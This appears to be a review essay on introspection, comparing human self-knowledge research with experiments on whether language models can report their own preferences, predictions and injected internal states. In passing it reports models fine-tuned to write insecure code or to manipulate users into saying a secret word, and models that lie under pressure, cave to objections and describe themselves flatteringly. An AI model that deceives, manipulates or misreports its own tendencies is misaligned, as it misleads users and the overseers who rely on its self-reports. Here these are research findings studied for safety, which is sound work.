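Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, compared people with outsiders. They recruited 300 people for each of three studies, and each person made 100 choices. In two studies, people chose between imaginary homes to rent, using tables that listed nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the third, they chose between real films and then had to watch the trailer for one they had picked. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it afterwards.

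Some people weigh every feature and add up the results. Others decide by a single feature, treat every feature they care about as equally important, or look only at which option is better on each feature, ignoring by how much. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone weighed and added, so they probably misjudged how well people knew their own methods. Morris and colleagues fitted a model of each method to each person's choices and found that only 40% of people used the full method of weighing and adding.

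The correlation between people's stated weights and the weights behind their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films. About half of those choosing homes had used a single feature, so they only had to name it. Without the people who used a single feature, who were fewer in the film study, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate in describing their method. Between 35% and 47% were right about all three shortcuts, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

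These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more.

New participants acted as observers: each saw all the choices one earlier participant had made and tried to work out that person's weights, with a bonus for accuracy. The people who had made the choices were more accurate, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. The choosers' reports therefore passed Nisbett and Wilson's test of awareness, even though these observers had far more information than Nisbett and Wilson's did.

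However, the task may have made self-knowledge easier. The table listed every feature that people later had to rate, whereas nothing drew the stocking shoppers' attention to position. Morris and colleagues accept that people may be less aware of features that nobody has spelled out for them.

The deciders' advantage also does not establish that they observed their own weighing directly. A decider may remember thinking "the cheap one again", and Ryle or Carruthers would count that silent remark as evidence available to her but not to the observer. Or she may be relying on something she has known about herself for years, such as that she hates small rooms. Morris and colleagues found some evidence against this second explanation. People with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate, and observers who resembled the decider in background did no better than others.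 These findings do not rule out the possibility that deciders relied on remembered silent remarks.

### Preferences that nobody could guess

Researchers can give a language model random preferences, which they cannot do with a person. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) assigned 100 characters one kind of choice each, so that Macbeth always chose between flats and Thor between refrigerators. Each kind of choice involved five features, and a computer drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each feature, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

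Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character. The examples contained the options and the choice, but not the weights. Both models learned the preferences well. When they chose between new pairs on a character's behalf, the weights estimated by regression from their choices correlated with the character's random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

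In separate conversations, the researchers showed the models a pair of options and asked how heavily they had weighted each feature, without letting them state a decision. The models therefore could not infer their preferences from choices in the conversation, which is how people learn their own preferences according to Bem's theory. The weights the models reported correlated with the weights they used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before fine-tuning, their answers correlated with those weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense could not explain the result.

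Further training made the reports more accurate. Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half, and the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They then tested 100 new characters whose preferences they had never trained, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals, so the models had to rely on their own assumptions about what each character would like. Training on reports raised these correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

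The training included nothing about Jean Valjean's taste in cereal, so it must have changed how the models used information they already had. It may have given them better access to their own preferences, or just taught them to use the scale from −100 to 100 more consistently. Common sense could also have guided both the choices and the reports for these characters, so this result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the one with random preferences.

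Plunkett and colleagues note that the trained models come close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people, but the two figures measure different things. The human figure averages each person's own correlation, and an observer could have guessed many of the preferences behind it.

### Choosing first, reporting later

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of models whose parameters are public. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained only an adapter, a small set of added parameters. During training they tracked two correlations. Decision performance is the correlation between the weights behind the model's choices and the random weights it was supposed to learn. Faithfulness is the correlation between the weights behind its choices and the weights it reports.

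The largest model, with 32 billion weights, was moderately faithful before training, probably because common sense shaped both its choices and its reports. As it learned the random preferences, its reports stopped matching its choices. A copy saved fairly early, at checkpoint 1,000, already had a decision performance of 0.82 but a faithfulness of only about 0.25. By checkpoint 3,000, decision performance had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report anything.

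If Hubinger was right about shared machinery, a model's self-description should change with its behaviour. Here it did, but only after a long period in which the model described its choices inaccurately.

The smaller models, with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights, all reached a decision performance of about 0.9, but their reports did not become faithful. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion weights even tended to run opposite to their choices, and Atkinson and colleagues do not know why.

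Atkinson and colleagues found a likely reason for the general failure. When they removed the adapter from one layer after another, the faithful copy's choices and reports changed five or six layers earlier than the unfaithful copy's. Preferences had apparently moved to earlier layers during training. They suggest that the network already had some mechanism for putting preferences into words, and that this mechanism could use the new preferences only if they were available early enough.

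To test this, they went back to the 14-billion-weight model, which has 40 layers. They trained adapters on only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers, so that the preferences had to be stored there. The model's reports became much more faithful. When they trained only later layers, faithfulness was about zero or negative. So the model had failed to report its preferences partly because ordinary fine-tuning stored them in the wrong layers, and not because of its size.

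The long delay is not a general rule. In Google's Gemma-4 models, faithfulness either rose together with decision performance or stayed low. Only some versions with 31 billion weights became both good at choosing and faithful.

The delay may also depend on how the model answers. In one run, Atkinson and colleagues let the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model write out its reasoning before it replied, and the early collapse in faithfulness largely disappeared. The model might have worked through the choice in writing and inferred its decision weights from that. If so, it was observing its own behaviour, which the separate conversations were supposed to prevent.

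### Whether choice and report have a common cause

A report can be faithful without being grounded in the preference it describes. Atkinson and colleagues reserve "introspection" for reports that are both faithful and grounded. Morris and Plunkett, who led the human study and the GPT-4o study, discuss this problem in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (2025). Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may make a model pick flats with low ceilings and, separately, store the fact that Macbeth likes low ceilings. The model's report would then be correct, but the preference that guided its choices would not have contributed to the report.

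Atkinson and colleagues looked for signs of a shared cause. They trained 32 pairs of very small adapters, each pair on the choices of one new character. They added one adapter in each pair to the early, unfaithful copy of the model and the other to the later, faithful copy. All the models chose well, but only those built on the later copy reported faithfully. The researchers then gradually increased each adapter from zero to full strength and estimated how much each of its parts contributed to the model's choices and to its reports.

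If the same parts do both jobs, the two sets of scores should be similar. Their average similarity was 0.34 in faithful models and 0.08 in unfaithful ones, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated patterns. In the faithful models, contributions to choices and to reports both peaked at layer 38 of 64. In the unfaithful models, contributions to reports also peaked at layer 38, but contributions to choices peaked at layer 49, which comes too late for layer 38 to use its output.

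These scores only estimate causal effects, so the researchers also intervened directly. They switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Unfaithful models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as faithful ones to recover the same share of the effect. This is good evidence that choice and report share more of their causes in the faithful models.

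The scores of the two groups overlap, so a single model's score is not enough to tell which group it belongs to. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", one that gets the right answer by an unrelated route.

The results make it less likely that the faithful models rely on a separate stored fact that plays no part in their choices, but they may still rely on a stored fact that they also use to choose. A woman who knows that her father dislikes coffee uses that knowledge both to order for him and to tell a waiter what he likes, without having to watch herself order. Similarly, a model might look up Macbeth's preferences once to choose and again to report. Its report would be based on the preferences but would contain no information about the process of choosing. Singh and colleagues make a similar point about the GPT-4o study,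 though they credit it with controlling for guessing from the prompt.

Morris and colleagues propose an experiment on people that could distinguish these possibilities. Subtle visual cues can change how much weight someone gives a feature. If people could report such a change, which they had no reason to expect, their reports would be hard to explain by what they already knew about their tastes. To apply the same reasoning to a language model, researchers would have to change how it weighs the options on one occasion without changing its stored preferences, then see whether its report changes.

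### Macbeth's preferences and the model's own

The comparison with the woman's father also raises the question of whose preferences these are. The prompts in both studies told the model to imagine being a particular character, so it may have learned a hundred facts about characters rather than about itself. A reader could similarly learn Macbeth's taste in flats from a long enough list of his purchases.

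This objection weakens the case for calling the reports self-knowledge, though they are still accurate about the model's behaviour, since the model does choose by those weights when it plays Macbeth. To test the objection, researchers could ask the model how Macbeth would weigh ceiling height, without asking it to be Macbeth. If it answered equally well, knowledge of the character would be enough to explain its success.

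Jan Betley and colleagues had avoided this problem in *Tell me about yourself* (2025) by asking models about themselves. They fine-tuned models to prefer risky gambles, to write insecure code, or to steer a person into saying a secret word. The training examples displayed the behaviour but never described it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that a model trained on gambles answered "risk-seeking" when asked how it tends to choose between lotteries. Betley and colleagues said it was unclear whether the behaviour caused the report or the training caused both.

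In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated all three experiments on models with public weights. They used an adapter so small that it could push the activations of only one layer in one direction. Even so, the models described themselves correctly in 100% of answers about risk and 85% of answers about code. In the game, they identified their secret word in 66% of answers when it was "ring" and 56% when it was "spring". Adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations, without an adapter, worked about as well.

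*Emergent Introspective Awareness* takes an earlier result of this kind, for risk, as a sign that the reports come partly from an introspective mechanism. A simpler possible explanation is that a constant push towards anything to do with risk could make a model both take the gamble and answer "risk" to one of the questions, "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" The choice and the answer would then have a common cause, and the model could give the answer without any information about its choices.

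The models also did not seem to gain a general ability to describe themselves. Bozoukov and colleagues found that the directions for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common. When they used the direction from one experiment in the other, the models described themselves correctly in only 10% to 22% of answers.

In models without such fine-tuning, a tendency and the model's description of it can be almost completely independent. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four models of 7 to 8 billion weights by shifting their activations along chosen directions. They measured risk-taking in two games and self-description in two questionnaires. Directions derived from descriptions of adventurous people had a clear effect on self-description in 31 of 40 tests, but never on behaviour. Directions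 derived from the models' own choices changed behaviour in all 16 tests, but changed self-description only slightly.

This counts against the idea that models in general have one disposition governing both what they do and what they say about it. It is less clear that this is a failure of self-knowledge. The directions from the models' own choices kept only 7% of their effect when the researchers switched to the other game, so they may have represented something like "turn over more cards" rather than "take risks", and a questionnaire about bold investments would not measure that.

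Ordinary training seems to leave models with little information about what sets them apart. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure. The models' predictions correlated with their actual behavior at only 0.04. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but it was 0.28 when the researchers asked about capable AI agents in general instead.

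The models in the fine-tuning experiments had an unusual advantage, because they were trained on thousands of examples of the behaviour they later described. This sometimes produced accurate self-description without anyone training for it, so self-knowledge can be a by-product. Several Qwen models, however, learned to choose just as well without becoming able to describe how they chose. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the models could already put a character's preferences into words, and that training sometimes stored the new preferences where that ability could use them. This is more plausible than the argument from simplicity, because training on choices never rewarded a correct report, and a model with no self-description would have been simpler still.

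## Predicting one's own behaviour better than an outsider can

Most people assume that they know how they behave better than anyone else does. Vazire and Mehl (2008), in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, documented how strong this belief is and then tested it. They compared people's ratings of their own typical behaviour, and ratings by others who knew them, with recordings of their daily behaviour. Neither perspective was best overall, and each was more accurate for some behaviours than for others. The two often predicted behaviour independently, so an acquaintance could know something that the person had missed. Vazire later concluded from this and other work that people know themselves about as well as others know them, but no better.

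In the study by Morris and colleagues, people who chose between homes did better than their observers. But they had only just made their choices, and the observers were strangers. The question here is how well people can predict what they usually do, compared with a friend who has watched them for years.

Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, proposed that people should be more accurate than others about their own hard-to-observe traits, such as neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious or low. Others should be more accurate about traits that reflect well or badly on a person, such as intelligence. In a summary for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire reported that people's ratings of their own intelligence and beauty had almost no relation to reality, with some people rating themselves too high and others too low. The people close to them often gave even higher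 ratings, but still rated the smartest and most beautiful people highest.

The evidence is mixed for traits that are easy to see and fairly neutral. According to Luan and colleagues (2019), Vazire found that people predicted their own talkativeness as well as those who knew them did. W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, part of a psychology textbook, describes a 1996 study in which acquaintances predicted a person's behaviour better than the person did in nearly every comparison, including talkativeness. The textbook also states, as Vazire does, that people know their own emotions better than anyone else does.

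The inferential account can explain most of this. A woman has more evidence than her friends about her worries, because she can hear her own silent speech, but not much more about how often she talks. Her judgement of her own intelligence suffers because, according to Vazire's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (National Humanities Center, 2010), strong motives can distort self-ratings in many directions. The results do not count against an inner sense, though, because a monitor that detects current states would not by itself record what a person does over several months.

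### One model predicts itself and another predicts it

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with language models. They asked a model to predict a property of its answer to a prompt, without writing out any reasoning, then gave it the original prompt in a separate conversation to check the prediction. For example, a model might complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", in which case the correct prediction for the second letter would be "u". In other tests, the model predicted whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The researchers asked about properties because a model asked for the answer itself could have ignored the question and just completed the prompt.

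Untrained models did about as well as they would have by always giving the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples about its own behaviour and tested it on tasks not in the training data. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

To test whether an outsider could learn just as much from the same examples, the researchers also trained models to predict one another. GPT-4o predicted the behaviour of Llama 70B, a model from Meta, with 31.8% accuracy, while Llama predicted itself with 48.5%. Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4%. Since each model predicted itself better than the other did, the advantage did not come from one being more capable. GPT-3.5, an older model, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

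More data did not help the outsider much. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama's behaviour levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. Telling an outsider that it was predicting another model made almost no difference either.

The models trained on their own behaviour also predicted how likely their alternative answers were, although their training examples gave only the most likely answer. For example, if a model continues a list of animals with "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, the second letter is "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. A well-calibrated model would predict those letters in the same proportions. On a task of this kind, training on its own behaviour reduced Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while training on another model's behaviour reduced it only to 21.3.

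Binder and colleagues also tested whether self-predictions change along with behaviour, which is the test needed for Hubinger's argument about shared machinery. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which involved self-prediction. On prompts where this training had changed its behaviour, GPT-4o predicted the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. On questions about ethical stance, which have only two possible answers, it predicted the new behaviour 76% of the time.

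This only partly supports Hubinger, because on average across all the properties, more than 40% of the predictions matched neither the old behaviour nor the new.

The ability was also narrow. Models struggled to predict the third word of an answer or the name of the main character in a story they would write. They could not detect a bias towards particular opinions in their own answers. The training did not consistently improve their performance on broader tests of self-knowledge or on tasks that required copies of a model to coordinate.

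### Comparing a model with its near twins

A model might predict itself better than an outsider does just because it resembles itself more than the outsider does. In the same way, a woman who assumes that everyone orders what she would order will be right about herself, often right about her sister and usually wrong about strangers, even though she never considers any particular person's tastes.

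In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) controlled for this kind of resemblance. They tested 21 models with public weights, including some that differed only in the random numbers their training started from. None had been trained to predict its own behaviour.

One experiment used pairs of sentences such as "The dogs by the gate bark" and "The dogs by the gate barks". The researchers measured a model's preference directly by calculating

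log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence),

where P is the probability the model assigns to a sentence. If a model considers the first sentence 20 times as probable as the second, the difference is about 3. The researchers also asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and measured how strongly it favoured one reply. A model that can introspect on its probabilities should give replies that match its own probabilities more closely than those of a very similar model.

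On the 294 pairs where at least 5% of the models disagreed, a model's replies fitted its own probabilities no better than those of a nearly identical model. The researchers found the same when models chose between two possible next words, even in nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where there was no correct answer that all the models could have learned. After the researchers allowed for similarity between models, the models' replies fitted their own probabilities slightly less well than expected.

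Comparing a model with a near twin is a demanding test, but it can hide self-knowledge, because if the two have almost identical probabilities, even a perfect report of one model's probabilities will fit both. The correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities is therefore stronger evidence. A model that could read its own probabilities should show a high correlation, but in the grammar experiment it never exceeded 0.25. The models usually answered the grammar questions correctly, so the low correlation was not simply due to misunderstanding. They seem to judge sentences using information other than the probabilities they use to write.

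### Comparing equally cheap methods

These studies count accurate self-prediction as evidence of introspection only when an outsider cannot match it. Comșa and Shanahan deliberately chose a less demanding definition, which requires only that a self-report be accurate and partly caused by the state it describes. This definition is compatible with theories that people understand themselves the same way they understand others, and it does not imply that the system is conscious.

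*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* gives a counterexample. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. The man reads it and correctly says he has a fever. His fever helped cause his report, so the report fits the lighter definition, but anyone else in the room could have learned about the fever the same way.

The paper proposes a stricter criterion, under which a process counts as introspection only if it gives information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less. Inferring the temperature from generated text does not meet this criterion, but reporting something that an outsider could find only through a computationally intensive analysis of the model's activations would.

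The paper's temperature tests weaken Comșa and Shanahan's example more than their definition. Four models from OpenAI and Google nearly always reported a "high" temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a "low" one after writing a factual sentence. They did no better than guessing, and neither did other models that judged the same sentences, so the self-reports were too unreliable to satisfy even the lighter definition.

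The thermometer example is a better argument. The criterion also fits the reason developers want introspective models, which is to learn things that are hard to find out in other ways. But the criterion makes introspection depend on what tools outsiders have. If a cheap scanner could read people's thoughts more reliably than they report them, people would no longer count as introspecting, although nothing in their minds would have changed. As the terms are used here, the criterion is a good test of privileged access but too strict as a definition of introspection.

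### Self-prediction without training

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) looked for a self-advantage in models that they had not trained to predict themselves. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks, which the model must do without written reasoning. In two, it predicts one of the first ten words of its answer, and the choice it would make after thinking through an ethical dilemma. In the other two, it identifies which of five similar questions led to an answer it gave, and guesses a secret word from clues written by another copy of itself.

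On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.021). However, the outside models were weaker predictors than those in Binder's study, because they had not trained on the target model's behaviour, and they were not closely similar to it. A model that gives its own answer whichever model it is asked to predict will do well on itself and worse on others. The secret-word game was also too easy to reveal much, since every model scored above 90%.

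In the ethical dilemmas, the researchers also asked GPT-5.2, without written reasoning, for its immediate choice and for a prediction of what it would choose after reasoning. The predictions were closer than the immediate choices to what it actually chose after reasoning. Naphade and colleagues take this to show that the model has access to its longer-term behaviour. But asking a model for a considered choice may just make it consider the dilemma more carefully. This explanation fits their analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, whose late layers drew on information from more of the text when it predicted its considered choice. The researchers themselves suggest that this produced a broader analysis of the dilemma.

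They also trained the smaller Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to certain questions with arbitrary words. It could then predict the word for a given question, although they had never trained it to do so. The model could have done this by giving the word it had learned to produce after that question, without modelling its own behaviour. To rule out this shortcut, Binder and colleagues had asked about properties of an answer.

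### Information about whether an answer will be right

People can often tell that they know a name before they can recall it. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for similar information inside three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using that model's activations at the end of the question. They trained a second classifier to predict the first model's correctness from a different model's activations.

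On the full set of questions, the outside classifiers generally did as well as those that used the model's own activations. Ashuach and colleagues suspected this was because the same questions were hard for different models. On about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, two models were either both right or both wrong, so signs that one model would succeed also predicted the other's success.

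They therefore looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now gave an advantage of about 5%, in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but in mathematics there was still no advantage. The factual advantage grew through the layers, which would make sense if it came from retrieving a fact. Different models may have memorised different facts, while a hard equation may be hard for all of them.

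Selecting these questions puts the outsider at a disadvantage, because any sign in its activations that it will answer correctly predicts the wrong result for the other model. The 5% may therefore exaggerate a model's advantage in ordinary use. But the researchers selected the mathematical questions in the same way and found no advantage there, so the selection alone does not explain the result on factual questions.

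These classifiers show that a network contains information about whether it will answer correctly, but they don't show that it can report this information, and Hubinger's argument had the same gap.

### Describing what one tends to do

Blandfort and Pawar asked models for predictions closer to the personality ratings in Vazire's studies. They used nine evaluations that measure how often a model does things such as give up a correct answer when a user objects, lie under pressure or break the rules of a task. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without written reasoning. Each model had to predict how its behaviour would vary between situations, such as how often it would give in to a user's objections on questions about law or biology. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would never give in on any subject, and made the same prediction for AI assistants in general.

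The table gives the average correlation between each kind of prediction and the model's measured behaviour.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, given a record of its past behaviour | 0.19 |
| Another model, given the same record | 0.28 |
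| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance, so there is no clear difference between asking the model about itself and asking it about a generic agent. A model's answers also fitted other models' behaviour (0.25) almost as well as its own (0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave and apply it to themselves. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's explanation of why shoppers cite the quality of the stockings.

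The models did differ in ways they could have described. In a capability test, only about 4% of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour was specific to that model, because the models mostly did badly on the same subjects. But in some tests of following a company's policy over several steps, the figure was about 97%. Poor self-prediction on those tests is harder to interpret, because the models were shown only the start of each task and would have had to predict a long series of events.

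Asking a model about itself made its answers more flattering. When a high rate was harmful, the model's estimate for itself was 15 percentage points lower than its estimate for a generic agent. The difference was 9 points when the model could see the exact questions. On capability, where a high rate is good, its estimates were higher for itself than for a generic agent. In Vazire's studies, by contrast, some people overestimated their intelligence and looks while others underestimated them. A bias in one direction is easier to correct, and asking the model about AI agents in general removes much of it without making the predictions less accurate.

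Newer and larger models did no better in this study, which included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for these models than for smaller ones, though the margin of error does not rule out a modest improvement. Larger models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but not at identifying how they themselves differed from other assistants.

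Blandfort and Pawar then fine-tuned four models on records of their own tendency to say yes to various kinds of question. All four became better at predicting this tendency, but the training also changed it. Blandfort and Pawar therefore say that a trained model may partly describe the model it used to be. This fits Qwen2.5-72B, whose predictions correlated more strongly with its old behaviour (0.95) than with its new behaviour (0.85). But the predictions of Llama, which changed the most, correlated more strongly with its new behaviour (0.93) than with its old behaviour (0.74), much as Binder's results would suggest.

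They also repeated Binder's training on four models. Llama's accuracy in predicting properties of single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and Qwen3-30B's rose from 34.2% to 70.2%. But the training did little to improve the correlation between these two models' self-reports and their behaviour across situations, which rose from 0.18 to 0.19 for Llama and from 0.13 to 0.20 for Qwen.

### Why the studies disagree

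| Study | What the model or classifier predicts | Training in self-prediction | Outsider | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of one short answer | 30,000 examples | A different model with equivalent training | 13 to 17 points for GPT-4o and Llama |
| Song and colleagues | The model's preference between sentences or words | None | Other models, including near twins | None |
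| Naphade and colleagues | A word, choice, question or secret word | None | Other models without examples | Yes, on average |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Whether one answer will be right | None for the model | A classifier using another model's activations | About 5% on facts, none in mathematics |
| Blandfort and Pawar | How often the model does something | None in the main test | Other models, or the same question about AI agents | No reliable advantage |

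A model's advantage over outside observers seems to depend most on what it has to predict. The advantage is clearest when the model predicts a single answer that it is about to give or could give, and it disappears when the model predicts how it behaves across many situations. People show a roughly similar pattern, since they know their own feelings better than others do but are no better than others at describing their own usual behaviour.

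Training also matters. GPT-4o presumably processed the prompt about the mountain in much the same way before and after it learned to predict itself, but it could reliably say something about its answer only after that training. Models in Geiping's study similarly had to learn to report which parts of the network they had used. Song and colleagues did not train their models to report their probabilities, so their results do not rule out that the models could learn to do so.

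The choice of outsider could still explain some of the self-prediction advantage Binder found. None of these studies trained a near twin of the model on Binder's task. If a twin with the same training predicted the model as well as the model predicted itself, the advantage would be due to the similarity between the two models. If the twin did worse where the two models' answers differed, that would be much stronger evidence that each model draws on its own states.

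### Whether simulating an answer is self-knowledge

Binder and colleagues suspect that their models simulate themselves. Early layers would compute the answer, "Fuji", and later layers would extract its second letter. This would explain why the models failed at predictions about stories, because a network produces one word at a time and cannot write a whole story in a single pass. It would also explain why the predictions changed when the behaviour did.

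Blandfort and Pawar offer a related hypothesis about why this training does not improve self-description more generally. When a model reads a prompt, its activations contain information about the answer it is about to give, so training only has to connect that information to a report. But no single pass contains information about how often the model would give in across a thousand conversations. Training can at most teach the model a fact about that rate, which will not help it describe other behaviours. They leave open whether being able to detect altered activations could help a model describe its tendencies.

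Their claim that self-simulation is not self-knowledge is right about tendencies but too strong as a general claim. Simulation resembles Evans's procedure of looking at the world to learn one's own mind. A man who wants to know what he would order at a restaurant can read the menu and see what he chooses. He learns something about himself without needing stored facts about his tastes. A friend who reads the same menu learns only what she would order herself.

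One objection is that an outsider who can run a language model can also predict its behaviour. Anyone who wants to know the second letter of Llama's answer can give Llama the prompt and read the answer. This takes about as much computation as asking Llama to predict the letter, and it is far more accurate. Llama's prediction therefore would not count as introspection under the equal-computation criterion, although the paper that proposes the criterion cites Binder's results as evidence of privileged self-access. The outsiders in Binder's study did worse partly because they could not run the model they were predicting.

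A model that predicts its own behaviour by simulating itself has no practical advantage over someone who can run it, but that person is using the model's own process to get the answer. If a scientist could copy a man and give the copy a menu, she would learn what the man would order, but he would still have his own way of finding out.

Maxwell denied that predicting its own outputs would make a network aware of itself as an entity. Maxwell's objection here would be a different one, that simulation does not require such awareness. A model can work out that it would answer "Fuji", and then that the second letter is "u", without any information that distinguishes it from other models. This gives it the answer but no information about the process that produced it, and it may have no self-model in the sense of stored information about itself.

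In principle, a model could learn about its tendencies by simulating many situations and counting the results. Blandfort and Pawar propose testing this by having a model write its answer to each test question before predicting its behaviour. If its predictions improve, it can simulate itself but does not do so unprompted. They also propose comparing the model's single estimate of its overall rate with the average of its separate predictions for each question. If the average is more accurate, the model can predict individual answers but has trouble combining them, which another program could do instead.

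## Noticing a change made inside the model

A model can predict its own behaviour by working out what it would answer, without any information about its internal states. To find out whether models have such information, researchers have altered a model's activations while it runs, without changing its input text, and tested whether it can detect the change. They can check the model's answer because they made the change themselves. Hurlburt had no comparable way to check the shopper's report of wondering about cereal.

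### Injecting a concept

The main method is concept injection. If the concept is bread, the researchers prompt the model with "Tell me about bread" and record its activations in one layer just before it replies. They do the same with many other words and average those recordings. Subtracting this average from the recording for bread leaves a list of numbers, called a concept vector, that mostly reflects bread in particular.

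A real vector contains thousands of numbers, but three invented ones can illustrate the arithmetic. If the activations are (2, 5, 1) for bread and average (2, 1, 3) for other words, the vector is (0, 4, −2). The researchers then start a new conversation that does not mention bread. As the model processes it, they change the activations in the chosen layer:

new activations = old activations + strength × concept vector.

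At a strength of 2, they add (0, 8, −4). A strong enough injection makes the model write about bread whatever the topic.

In the new conversation, the researchers tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so on half the trials. They ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about. On control trials they inject nothing. The question is worded the same way on every trial, so someone who sees only the text cannot tell which trials include an injection. Here, the model counts as detecting injections if it reports them more often when they are present than when they are absent.

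### Lindsey's four criteria

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced this test in 2025 in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He sets four criteria for introspective awareness. Two of them require that a model's description of its internal state be accurate and that the state caused the description. These roughly match what "faithful" and "grounded" mean here.

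The third criterion is that the cause must affect the report through a path inside the model. If the bread vector makes a model write three sentences about sourdough and the model then reports a fixation on bread, it may have inferred the fixation from its own text, as any reader could.

The fourth criterion is that the model must represent the fact that it is in the state, not just put the state into words. Suppose researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. The question may lead it to begin "I am thinking about", and the push then makes "love" the most likely next word. It could give this answer without registering anything about itself. Asking whether it detects an unexpected thought is a harder test, because pushing it towards "bread" does not obviously make it more likely to say "yes". Lindsey regards success on this test as indirect evidence and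 accepts that he has not shown that the model meets the fourth criterion.

### One trial in five

Lindsey tested nine released Claude models by injecting vectors for 50 words. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and injection strength. The released models reported no injections in 100 control trials. An underlying false-alarm rate of 1% could easily produce that result, but it would still be far below the 20% success rate.

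The model failed in several ways. After a weak injection, it usually reported nothing. After a very strong one, it lost track of the question. For example, injecting "dust" led it to describe a speck of dust as if it could see one. In one trial where the injected concept was "ocean", Opus 4.1 denied detecting any injected thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm, so the concept had influenced its words without leading to a report.

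To check whether injection simply makes a model say yes, Lindsey also injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no". It did not say yes more often. But the results depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When he left out the explanation and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

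Another of his experiments resembles the one with switched photographs. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of the conversation and then asked the model whether it had meant to say the word. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as intentional if he had also injected the bread vector earlier in the conversation. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text. This experiment worked best at a different layer from the one with injected thoughts, which suggests that more than one mechanism is involved.

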